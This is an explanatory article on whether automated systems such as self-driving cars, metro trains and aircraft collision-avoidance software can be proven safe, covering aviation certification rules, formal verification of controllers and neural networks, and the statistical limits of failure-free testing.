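# Can automation be proven safe in all foreseeable operating conditions, and when can people stop monitoring it?

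## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Many new cars can steer, brake and keep their distance on a highway while the driver watches the road. The driver may do little steering or braking for an hour, but still has to notice if the car drifts toward a barrier or fails to react to a stopped truck, and take control at once. People do similar monitoring wherever automation (a machine or program that carries out a task a person would otherwise do) can do the work but can't yet be left alone. Airline pilots watch autopilots, and doctors check the output of software that reads scans.

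A common rule is that people should stay responsible for an automated system, and monitor it continuously, until someone has proven it safe in all foreseeable operating conditions. Foreseeable operating conditions are the situations the system's makers could reasonably anticipate, including bad weather, broken parts and other people's mistakes. Continuous monitoring means that a person watches the automation whenever it is running and is ready to step in immediately. Unsupervised operation means that nobody is assigned to watch continuously, although staff may help when the system alerts them.

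The rule combines two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. The first is that this kind of proof is possible for machines. The second is that human monitoring makes an unproven machine safer.

### Billings's principles

The reasoning behind the rule is older than self-steering cars, and much of it comes from aviation. Charles Billings, a specialist in aerospace medicine, spent decades at NASA working with pilots, airlines and aircraft makers. He wrote *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) in response to a mixed safety record. Highly automated airliners with two-person crews had been flying for ten years, and US accident rates had stayed level or fallen. Yet several accidents, and a larger number of less serious incidents, had resulted from how crews and automation interacted.

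Billings starts from an assumption, that the human operator will go on bearing the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. US regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to match. The rest follows as a chain:

- To carry that responsibility, the pilot must be in command.
- To command effectively, the pilot must be involved, either by flying the aircraft or by managing the people and machines that do.
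- To be involved, the pilot must be informed about the state and progress of the flight.
- The pilot must be able to monitor the automation.
- The automation must therefore be predictable, because a pilot recognizes a fault by comparing what the aircraft is doing with a mental model of what it normally does.

The last two principles are that the automation must also monitor the pilot, since people fail too, and that each must have information about the other's intended actions. The pilot must know what the automation is set to do, and the automation must have data on what the pilot intends.

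Even if machines can perform nearly every task in a flight, Billings argues for keeping a pilot because aviation is not a fully controlled system. Weather is not fully predictable, and aircraft break in ways their designers did not imagine, as when a DC-10's engine failed catastrophically at Sioux City in 1989. Billings also warned that flight-critical computers "are likely to fail in unpredicted ways at unpredictable times." People can reason under uncertainty and improvise when a failure is new.

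The modern rule differs from these principles in two respects. It requires uninterrupted watching, whereas Billings requires only that the pilot be *able* to monitor. It also lets monitoring end once the automation is proven safe, and Billings's list has no such provision. Billings wants pilots to be able to monitor because it keeps them on top of the situation and because automated systems are fallible. A proof of safety would remove only the second reason. Billings also sets fully autonomous systems aside as not human-centered by definition, since people have no critical role in them once the design is finished.

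### "Any foreseeable operating condition" in aircraft law

The wording of that exit resembles a phrase from Section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309), which covers the equipment and systems of large airliners. LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations* preserves the older text, under which required equipment had to perform its intended functions "under any foreseeable operating condition."

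The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, removed those words in 2024. Its final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect that September and instead requires equipment to "perform as intended under the airplane operating and environmental conditions." When the FAA proposed the change in 2022, it explained that volcanic ash clouds are foreseeable, but that it had never required manufacturers to show that an airplane could fly safely through one. It relied on forecasts and air traffic control to keep airplanes out. Dropping "any foreseeable" brought the text into line with that practice and with the European rule.

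The accompanying guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), lists the conditions that count, including the full normal operating envelope in the airplane's flight manual, any changes to that envelope during emergency procedures, and the outside conditions the airplane can reasonably be expected to meet, such as turbulence, lightning and rain. Certification standards and precedent limit how severe those conditions need to be. So even in one of the most tightly regulated forms of transport, approval does not require proof of safety in all foreseeable conditions, and operators deal with some foreseeable dangers by avoiding them.

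The regulation does not require that nothing ever fail, either. It ties the permitted likelihood of a failure to the harm the failure would do. Failures with no effect on safety have no limit. For the rest, the FAA sets these ceilings:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Ceiling per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
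| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

"Extremely improbable" is also defined in words, as a failure that nobody expects to occur during the entire operational life of all airplanes of that type. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and with few exceptions this applies however unlikely the failure is. Designers have to assume that any one part can break on any flight.

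The one-in-a-billion figure has a surprisingly rough origin, which the FAA guidance recounts. In the 1960s British regulators certifying the supersonic Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a budget of one in ten million. They then assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred separate ways to suffer a catastrophic system failure, and divided the budget equally:

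10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure condition.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. It does not treat them as accident-rate goals, and a calculated result up to three times the target can still pass. Meeting the target is also not enough by itself, because a calculation that puts a failure's probability below one in a billion does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

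Suppose a thousand airplanes of one type each fly 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in all. A failure condition exactly at the target limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times over the life of the fleet, which fits the definition in words. With a hundred such conditions, the expected total would be six. Most real failure conditions should fall well below their limits, but the standard still leaves some residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place.

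### Four meanings of "proven safe"

"Proven safe" can mean any of four things, and a system can meet one of these standards while failing another.

In the mathematician's sense, *proven* means proved from assumptions. In formal verification, engineers write a model of the system and a precise specification, then prove that the model meets the specification, usually with a computer checking each step. They might prove that a car's controller always leaves room to stop if the brakes deliver a certain force and the sensors report distances within a certain error. The conclusion is certain if the assumptions hold, but they may not hold on a patch of ice.

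Safety is *shown by statistics* when the evidence is a record of operation. After enough hours or miles with few enough failures, an analyst can say with a stated level of confidence that the failure rate is below some bound. The analyst doesn't need to understand how the system works internally. The bound applies only to conditions like those in the record and to the version of the system that produced it.

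"Proven" can mean *argued to a regulator's satisfaction*. Regulators approve airliners based on a mixture of analysis, tests, service experience and engineering judgment. In several industries, the developer assembles such material into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some of the evidence concerns how people built the system rather than how it behaves. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex, integrated system may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states it could enter. It allows manufacturers to rely instead on "development assurance", a disciplined process for catching errors in requirements, design and software, which becomes more rigorous as the possible harm grows.

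The sense *shown to be better than people* depends on which people the system is compared with. An automated car might crash less often than the average driver but more often than a sober, attentive one. A system can also meet this standard and still kill people in situations its makers foresaw.

The rule's phrase "in all foreseeable conditions" best fits the first sense, since a proof can cover every case that its model includes. Much of the public argument about driverless cars uses the fourth sense. If one person demands proof in the first sense and another offers it in the fourth, both can be right about the facts and still disagree about whether the driver may look away.

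### Who watches the road

Makers of automated vehicles reduce what they have to prove by specifying the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to work, called its operational design domain. For a car, these might be divided highways, in daylight, below 60 miles per hour, without snow. The same idea applies in other fields, where a medical device is meant for a certain range of patients and a drone for a certain block of airspace.

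A domain with edges raises the question of what happens at the edge. The fallback is whatever brings the system to a safer state when it fails or leaves its domain, and it can be a person or the machine itself. When the fallback is a person, control has to pass from the automation to that person, a step known as a takeover. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0, no sustained automation, to 5, a car that can drive itself wherever a human driver reasonably could. The three levels that matter most here differ in who watches and who is the fallback:

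| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The car | The driver, continuously | The driver, at once and often without warning |
| 3 | The car, within its domain | The car | The driver, when the car requests a takeover |
| 4 | The car, within its domain | The car | The car, which brings itself to a safe stop if necessary |

The levels describe how the work of driving is divided between the person and the car, not how good the car is. A Level 4 shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace may be a much simpler machine than a Level 2 car on a highway. Under the rule, a car should stay at Level 2 until it is proven safe. To move it to Level 4, its makers have to show that it drives safely inside its domain, and that it recognizes the edge of that domain and stops safely there. They do not have to show that it can drive in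 every condition. A blizzard is then a foreseeable condition that the car must handle by not driving, much as airliners avoid volcanic ash.

### Watching, intervening and answering

Discussions of "human oversight" often run together three duties that can belong to different people:

- Watching is paying attention to the automation and its surroundings.
- Being able to intervene takes working controls, enough information, enough time and the authority to use them.
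- Answering for the result falls on the person or company that has to explain, pay or accept punishment afterward. The law does not always pick the person who was watching.

Watching the road, intervening and answering for a collision are separate duties. A front-seat passenger can watch the road but has no brake pedal. A rider in a driverless taxi with a stop button can intervene to some extent without watching. The company that operates a driverless metro may have to answer for a collision that none of its staff saw coming. A Level 2 driver has to watch and intervene, and usually expects to answer for a collision as well. A Level 3 driver may stop watching but has to stay able to intervene.

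Billings distinguished responsibility, authority and monitoring, and held that responsibility justifies authority and that monitoring serves both. A later talk, reposted as *issues concerning human centered* (2017), sets out these ideas as a premise, an axiom and corollaries, a scheme that *Pitfalls of Automation* (2011) credits to Billings. The premise is that humans are responsible for outcomes. The axiom is that they must therefore be in command, with the means to intervene constructively. Being able to monitor is only a corollary. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who knew Billings, recalls him making the same argument in conversations about air traffic control, objecting that nobody can fairly hold controllers responsible without giving them full authority.

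### The rule as an argument

Put together, the rule amounts to something like this:

1. People answer for what an automated system does.
2. Whoever answers for it must be able to intervene.
3. Nobody can intervene in time without watching.
4. Until someone has proven the system safe in all foreseeable operating conditions, it may go wrong at any moment.
5. Until then, a person must watch it continuously.

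Step 1 doesn't specify which people are responsible, and a manufacturer can be responsible without being in the car. Level 3 driving in effect depends on step 3 being wrong, since it assumes that a warning can replace watching. The meaning of step 4 depends on which sense of "proven safe" is used. If the relevant kind of proof is unattainable, the condition after "until" in step 5 is never met and the monitoring becomes permanent.

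The argument also needs a premise that usually goes unstated, which is that *a human monitor catches what the automation gets wrong*. Without it, the five steps establish a duty to watch but give no reason to think that watching prevents harm. Suppose that a car makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 hours. A driver who catches 99 errors out of 100 reduces that to one uncorrected error in 100,000 hours. A driver who catches half of them reduces it only to one in 2,000. More generally, if the automation makes dangerous errors at rate *e*, the monitor catches a share *c* of them, and the monitor's own mistaken interventions cause harm at rate *h*, then the combined rate is

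*e*(1 − *c*) + *h*.

Monitoring lowers the risk only when *ec* is larger than *h*. Psychologists have studied the value of *c* in experiments on people who monitor automation.

Aircraft certification has a written version of the same premise. When a manufacturer's safety analysis depends on the crew noticing a failure and responding, the FAA expects the manufacturer to verify that the crew will recognize the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. The manufacturer should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and confirm complex cases in a simulator or in flight if necessary. But the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error. If the warning is recognizable and the required action does not overload the crew, the analysis may treat the action as "satisfactorily accomplished", which sets *c* equal to 1 in the notation above.

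## Mathematical proof that an automated system is safe

If automation never made dangerous errors, *e* in the formula above would be zero and a monitor could only do harm. Formal verification is the only kind of evidence intended to show that *e* is zero. Engineers have applied it to metro trains, collision-avoidance software for aircraft and the following distance of self-driving cars. The proofs have mostly held up, and the difficulties come from the assumptions that connect them to the physical world.

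### The parts of a proof

A driverless train approaching the end of its line makes a simple example. To prove that it stops in time, engineers need five things:

1. A *specification*, which states mathematically what must never happen. Here, the train must never pass the end of the track.
2. A *model of the system*. Every *T* seconds the controller reads the train's speed *v* and the distance *D* left to the end of the track. It then either brakes or lets the train accelerate at up to *a*.
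3. A *model of the surroundings*. The brakes always slow the train by at least *b*, and the readings are exact.
4. A *theorem*. If the train starts with enough room to stop, and everything behaves as modeled, it never passes the end of the track.
5. A *checker*, a program that accepts the proof only if every step follows logically from earlier ones.

A train moving at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. The controller may therefore allow acceleration only if

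*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*) ≤ *D*.

The left side is the distance the train covers before the next reading plus the distance it then needs to stop from its higher speed. The proof is by induction. The train begins with enough room to stop. If the inequality holds, the train will still have enough room at the next reading, even after accelerating. If it fails, the train brakes, and its stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the remaining track. The train therefore has room to stop at every moment.

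This short argument covers every speed and position, which no set of tests could do. But the checker examines only the logic, so it cannot detect that wet leaves on the rails have halved *b*, that a programmer copied the inequality wrongly into the real controller, or that nobody wrote a specification for the doors. For systems with finitely many states, engineers often use a program that explores every state the model can reach. This method, called model checking, cannot detect these problems either.

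### Paris Metro Line 14

The best-known success in transport is the control software of Paris Metro Line 14, which opened in October 1998. The line was fully automated from its first day, according to *Ligne 14 Heritage*, a page by the city's transport operator, RATP. The software's developers used the B method, in which engineers begin with an abstract description of what must always stay true, for example that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. They rewrite this description in stages until a program can translate it into code. Each stage generates proof obligations, small theorems that together establish that the new version still meets the requirements of the old one.

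The developers wrote over 110,000 lines of B models, which yielded 86,000 lines of code in the programming language Ada. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, gives a count of 27,800 proof obligations. Software proved most of them automatically. People spent 7.1 person-months guiding the proofs of the other 8.1%, or about 2,250.

*Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) reports that nobody found a bug in functional validation, integration, on-site tests or operation after the proofs were complete. *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) makes a similar claim for more than 25 years of service. Both papers come from CLEARSY, which makes and sells Atelier B, the software tool for the method, and so has a commercial interest in these claims. Still, a serious control fault would be hard to hide on a driverless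 line that carried about 80 million passengers in 2009.

The proofs covered only the software's safety-critical functions. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* states that the guarantee holds "in absence of failure of its components". Because a faulty chip can corrupt a correct program, the developers combined the proved software with a coded processor, which attaches check codes to the data to detect hardware errors.

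A closed metro line suits this kind of proof unusually well because it has several advantages that a car in the middle lane of a highway lacks. Trains move in one dimension along a track whose curves and gradients are all recorded. Platform doors keep people off the rails, and one system controls or detects every train, so the list of foreseeable operating conditions is short enough to write down. A train that can no longer determine its position can also simply stop, because the signaling holds the trains behind it.

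### Aircraft that might collide

Aircraft can move more freely than trains, and nearby aircraft may be under someone else's control. ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems developed under the FAA, advises pilots or drones how to avoid another aircraft. Its advice comes from a table, computed by an optimization program rather than written by hand, that scores each possible advisory for each combination of positions and speeds. The table is too large for anyone to check by reading it.

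In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Khalil Ghorbal and colleagues modeled collision avoidance as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion, such as an aircraft's climb, with sudden decisions, such as an order to descend. For each advisory, they worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid a near collision, and used a theorem prover to prove the result. They then compared these safe regions with the advice given by a development version of the system, ACAS X.

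The comparison turned up counterexamples, situations in which the pilot could follow the system's advice and, under the model's assumptions, still come too close to the other aircraft. This gave the developers specific cases to examine. The comparison did not show that the rest of the table was safe in every encounter, because the theorem assumes that the pilot responds as modeled and that the other aircraft holds a steady course. The theorem therefore does not cover a sudden turn by the other pilot, even though such a turn is foreseeable.

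The lookup table for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, took up so much memory that researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it. Each network has 300 artificial neurons in six layers. It takes in five numbers describing the encounter and scores five turn advisories, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest score. The neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A verifier can treat each neuron as either on or off, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations for each network.

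Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues made the problem manageable in *Reluplex* (2017). Their program adapts a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. They checked ten properties, one of which requires that the network not output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

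Verifying those networks is now routine. In the 2026 round of an annual contest for neural-network verifiers, three programs settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The property held in 139 cases, and the programs found a counterexample in the other 47. A counterexample does not necessarily mean a collision. Another of the ten properties concerns distant, much slower aircraft, and a network that violates it may only order an unnecessary turn. But these networks score extremely well on ordinary measures of accuracy, and testing could easily have missed such cases.

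### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Current verifiers calculate bounds on a network's possible outputs for a whole range of inputs at once. If the bounds rule out every bad output, the proof is finished. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones, for instance by considering a neuron's on and off cases separately, and tries again.

The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on four sets of networks show how little size alone explains:

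| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The transformers, a more complex kind of network, were far smaller than VGG-16 but much harder to verify. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while the remaining programs proved 111 or fewer.

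The verifiers also prove only narrow properties of image networks. A typical property is that the network's answer for one photograph stays the same however the pixels change within a small limit. The traffic-sign questions were of this kind. Two of the three networks recognized more than 95% of German road signs in ordinary tests, yet α,β-CROWN found a pixel change within the limit that altered the network's answer for 36 of the 45 questions, and it proved none of the other nine safe. A driver would care whether the network recognizes every stop sign, but nobody has a specification for that property because nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels.

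Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. One network in the contest classified 84% of a standard set of small images correctly, and for 66% of the set a verifier could prove that tiny changes to the image would not alter the correct answer. For changes four times as large, a network of the same design classified 57% correctly, with guarantees for 35%.

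Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues penalized 94 answers from the fourth-placed program as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, on a set of problems designed to expose mistakes by verifiers. A year earlier, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that an independent checker can confirm, but for now calling a program "verified" often means relying on the unchecked answer of another complicated program.

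### A provably safe following distance

The most influential attempt at a theorem for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their goal is a car that never *causes* an accident and that can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They do not aim for absolute safety, because a car boxed in by traffic on all sides can do nothing to stop another car from hitting it.

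This already falls short of proving safety in all foreseeable conditions. Being hit by a careless driver is about as foreseeable as anything on a road, and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

The best-known part of RSS is the distance a car should keep from the one in front. It extends the train calculation to an obstacle that is itself moving. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at *b*_max. The car behind takes a response time *ρ* to react, and in the worst case it spends that time accelerating at *a*. It then brakes at *b*_min, the least braking that anyone may rely on from it. With *v_r* for the speed of the rear car and *v_f* for the speed of the front car:

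- While responding, the rear car covers *v_r* *ρ* + ½*aρ*², and its speed rises to *v_r* + *ρa*.
- It then needs another (*v_r* + *ρa*)²/(2*b*_min) to stop.
- The front car travels *v_f*²/(2*b*_max) before it stops.

The gap has to make up the difference:

*d* = *v_r* *ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v_r* + *ρa*)²/(2*b*_min) − *v_f*²/(2*b*_max).

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough when the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear one, because once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

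Take both cars at 30 meters per second (67 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b*_min = 4 and *b*_max = 8 m/s²:

*d* = 15 + 0.25 + 31²/8 − 30²/16 = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 meters.

A good car on a dry road can brake at about 10 m/s². If the front car brakes that hard, it stops in 45 meters instead of 56, and the required distance rises to about 90 meters. A car following at exactly the proven 79 meters would hit the stopped car at about 9.5 m/s (21 mph). The crash would not contradict the theorem, which covers only front cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less. The rear car's own brakes matter even more. If they deliver 3 m/s² instead of 4, the required distance rises from the original 79 meters to 119.

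Assuming the worst for every number would require a much larger gap, and other cars would cut into it. The 79-meter gap is already generous, since drivers who leave two seconds at this speed leave 60 meters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a car that drives with some agility, because an overly defensive one confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. They leave the values to discussion with regulators. The choice of *b*_max is therefore partly a decision about how much residual risk to accept, even though it appears in the proof as a fact about cars.

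*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later made the reasoning more rigorous by formally verifying RSS, with separate theorems for cars traveling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other, where both must brake. It analyzes the two cases separately because it assumes that a car must stop completely and change gear to go from one to the other. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) sees RSS as valuable less for telling cars how to drive than for breaking safety down into concrete conditions that someone can check.

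All of these proofs take the speeds and distances as given, but a real car has to estimate them from cameras, radar and other sensors. A car that follows RSS perfectly can still hit a truck it doesn't detect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose validating perception statistically, using at least two independent sensing systems so that a dangerous mistake requires both to fail at once. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough. That figure depends on the systems failing independently, and heavy rain can degrade cameras and other sensors together.

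### Proving only the override

Most of the software in an automated car or robot is too complex to prove anything useful about. With run-time assurance, engineers leave the complex controller unproved and add a small monitor that checks its commands while the system is running. If a command would lead outside a set of safe states, the monitor overrides it and hands control to a simple fallback, usually braking. Only the monitor and the fallback need proofs. The inequality for the train could serve as the monitor's check on any controller, including a neural network, as long as the brakes came on whenever the inequality did not hold.

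The method replaces the continuous human monitor with a machine that isn't subject to boredom and reacts in milliseconds. The guarantee holds only if the monitor receives accurate information and acts early enough, the fallback is safe, and the faults that disable the main controller don't also disable the monitor.

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) tried the approach on a small four-wheeled robot meant for inspecting nuclear sites. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is widely used software that passes messages between a robot's parts. For safety, they required the robot to stop immediately when it detected an obstacle within 5 centimeters. A separate program checked the laser scanner's readings for obstacles. Whenever it sent a stop signal, a small program between the navigation system and the wheels replaced every movement command with zero.

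A model checker proved that whenever the safety program records that an obstacle is too close, it *eventually* records that the robot has stopped. A second tool, Dafny, proved that the override logic sends only zero-speed commands after a stop request and otherwise passes commands through unchanged.

Neither proof establishes the original requirement. The model checker could not express timing, so "immediately" became "eventually", and a robot that stopped a minute after hitting a barrel would satisfy the theorem. At one meter per second, the robot would cover the 5 centimeters in a twentieth of a second. The Dafny proof covered a model of the override, but the robot ran a separate version written in Python. Nobody verified the scanner's data, the message system or the operating system. The safety program also shared its scanner and computer with the navigation software, so one fault could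 have disabled both.

The safety system worked in a simulated waste store and in a laboratory with cones and barrels. In simulation it triggered often, even after the team adjusted the navigation software. In the laboratory the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that gaps remain and leave a guarantee for the whole system to future work. They also point out that stopping does not always make a robot safe, since it may stop beside a hazard. Stopping can also leave a car in danger, for example in a tunnel or on a railroad crossing.

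*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris, which its developers checked against 20 formal requirements. The physical hardware could not meet some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. The report describes assuring autonomous systems as an unresolved problem and lists modeling an unpredictable environment among the main challenges.

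### Guaranteed safe AI and the price of proof

The most ambitious plan would apply proof to AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that an AI system come with a world model describing how its actions affect the world, a safety specification defining which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm. The train example used the same three components, but here the world model must cover everything the AI system might affect, rather than just a track.

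Critics concentrate on the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that guarantees of this kind could at best cover rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a related argument about driving simulators in 2017. Suppose a simulator predicts one car's accident rate almost perfectly. Engineers then change the driving software, and the new version very rarely does something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator could have been accurate before without modeling that reaction, so its earlier accuracy is no evidence that it will predict the new accidents. A world model has the same problem whenever the AI system learns to do something new.

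Supporters can reply that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities, such as any braking up to 10 m/s², instead of predicting exactly what will happen. The proof then covers the whole range. This is a good answer when the range is known and the system can still do its job with the extra caution, which in the RSS example requires 11 more meters of road. But as the model allows for more possibilities, fewer actions remain provably safe, and the car boxed in by traffic has none. The disagreement is largely about how often useful systems will have no provably safe action. A cautious model may leave enough safe actions to run a metro line, or an insulin pump with a hard limit on the dose. It is much harder to say what model would be adequate for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people.

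AI is making proofs easier to produce. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues asked language models to write programs from formal specifications, with machine-checked proofs of correctness. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, the tool used for Safe-ROS, and on 27% in Lean, a more demanding proof language. AI can also write the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 contest, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck answered 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues recorded no incorrect results for it.

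Proofs that take little work to produce would close some of the gaps described above. The Safe-ROS team could verify the Python code itself, along with more of the software beneath it. Developers could also repeat a proof after every update, whereas miles driven with the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. But a machine-written proof still needs a specification that people have read and understood, or it may prove the wrong thing.

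On Line 14, guiding the difficult proofs took only 7.1 person-months, so proof was already practical there in the 1990s. Highway driving lacks a similar guarantee mostly because engineers don't know enough about the world, such as how hard the car ahead might brake or how often the sensors fail to detect a truck. A better prover can work out the consequences of assuming that the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² or 10 m/s², but engineers need data from real cars to decide which figure to use.

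## How much failure-free testing would be needed

Engineers test a system with the real brakes, sensors and weather that a proof makes assumptions about. They count its failures and estimate how often it will fail. But dangerous failures of a good system are so rare that a test may end before one happens, and a test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero.

### What a clean record shows

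Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, and a failure in one hour makes failures in other hours neither more nor less likely. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is then exp(−*λT*), where exp is the exponential function. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, an engineer finds the rate at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance:

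exp(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λ* = −ln(0.05)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*.

For any other confidence level *C*, the bound is −ln(1 − *C*)/*T*. After 3,000 hours without failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than once per 1,000 hours on average. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of running 3,000 hours without failure, not that the engineer's statement has a 95% probability of being true.

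The same formula appears in ISO 21448, an international standard for driving systems that can cause harm without any part breaking, for instance by misinterpreting what a sensor detects. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) stresses that engineers have to decide before testing how long the test will run and how many failures they will tolerate. Allowing one failure raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and allowing two raises it to 6.3. Extending a failed test until the figures improve gives a bad system extra chances to pass by luck.

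For the airliner target of one failure in a billion hours, *T* must be about 3 billion hours. A single unit would need 342,000 years to accumulate that. The fleet imagined earlier, a thousand airplanes that each fly 60,000 hours, would complete only 60 million hours before retirement. Even if the failure never happened in that time, the bound would be 5 in 100 million hours, which is 50 times the target.

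A passenger may care less about the bound than about the chance that the system will keep working. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two researchers on software reliability, worked this out in 1993 using Bayesian statistics. This approach starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The simplest prior of ignorance treats every rate as equally plausible. After *t* hours without failure, the probability of surviving another *s* hours is then

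*t*/(*t* + *s*).

When *s* equals *t*, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has about an even chance of getting through another year. For the imaginary fleet to have a 95% chance of completing its 60 million hours without the failure, the system would first need to run for 1.14 billion hours without it.

More than one prior can represent ignorance about the failure rate, and the choice affects the bound. The flat prior gives the same 3/*T* bound as before. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near zero and gives about 1.9/*T*, which cuts the required testing by more than a third without any new evidence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to justify a more favorable one.

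### Fixing bugs and adding versions

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for a way to avoid this much testing. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten units.

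Faster testing helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently in normal use. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing would be enough. A flight-control computer handles at least ten inputs a second, so testing it at a tenth of a second per input would be no faster than running it in flight.

Butler and Finelli next considered reliability-growth models, in which programmers test a program until it fails, fix the bug and repeat, then extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. The flight target allows about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach that level after programmers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Estimates for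 the six programs in the experiment ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Redundancy seems more promising. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about 3 inputs in 10¹². At one input per second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Engineers could test each version enough to establish the one-in-a-million rate, then calculate the system's failure rate from it.

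Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities underestimates how often they fail together if they tend to fail on the same inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of a program and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

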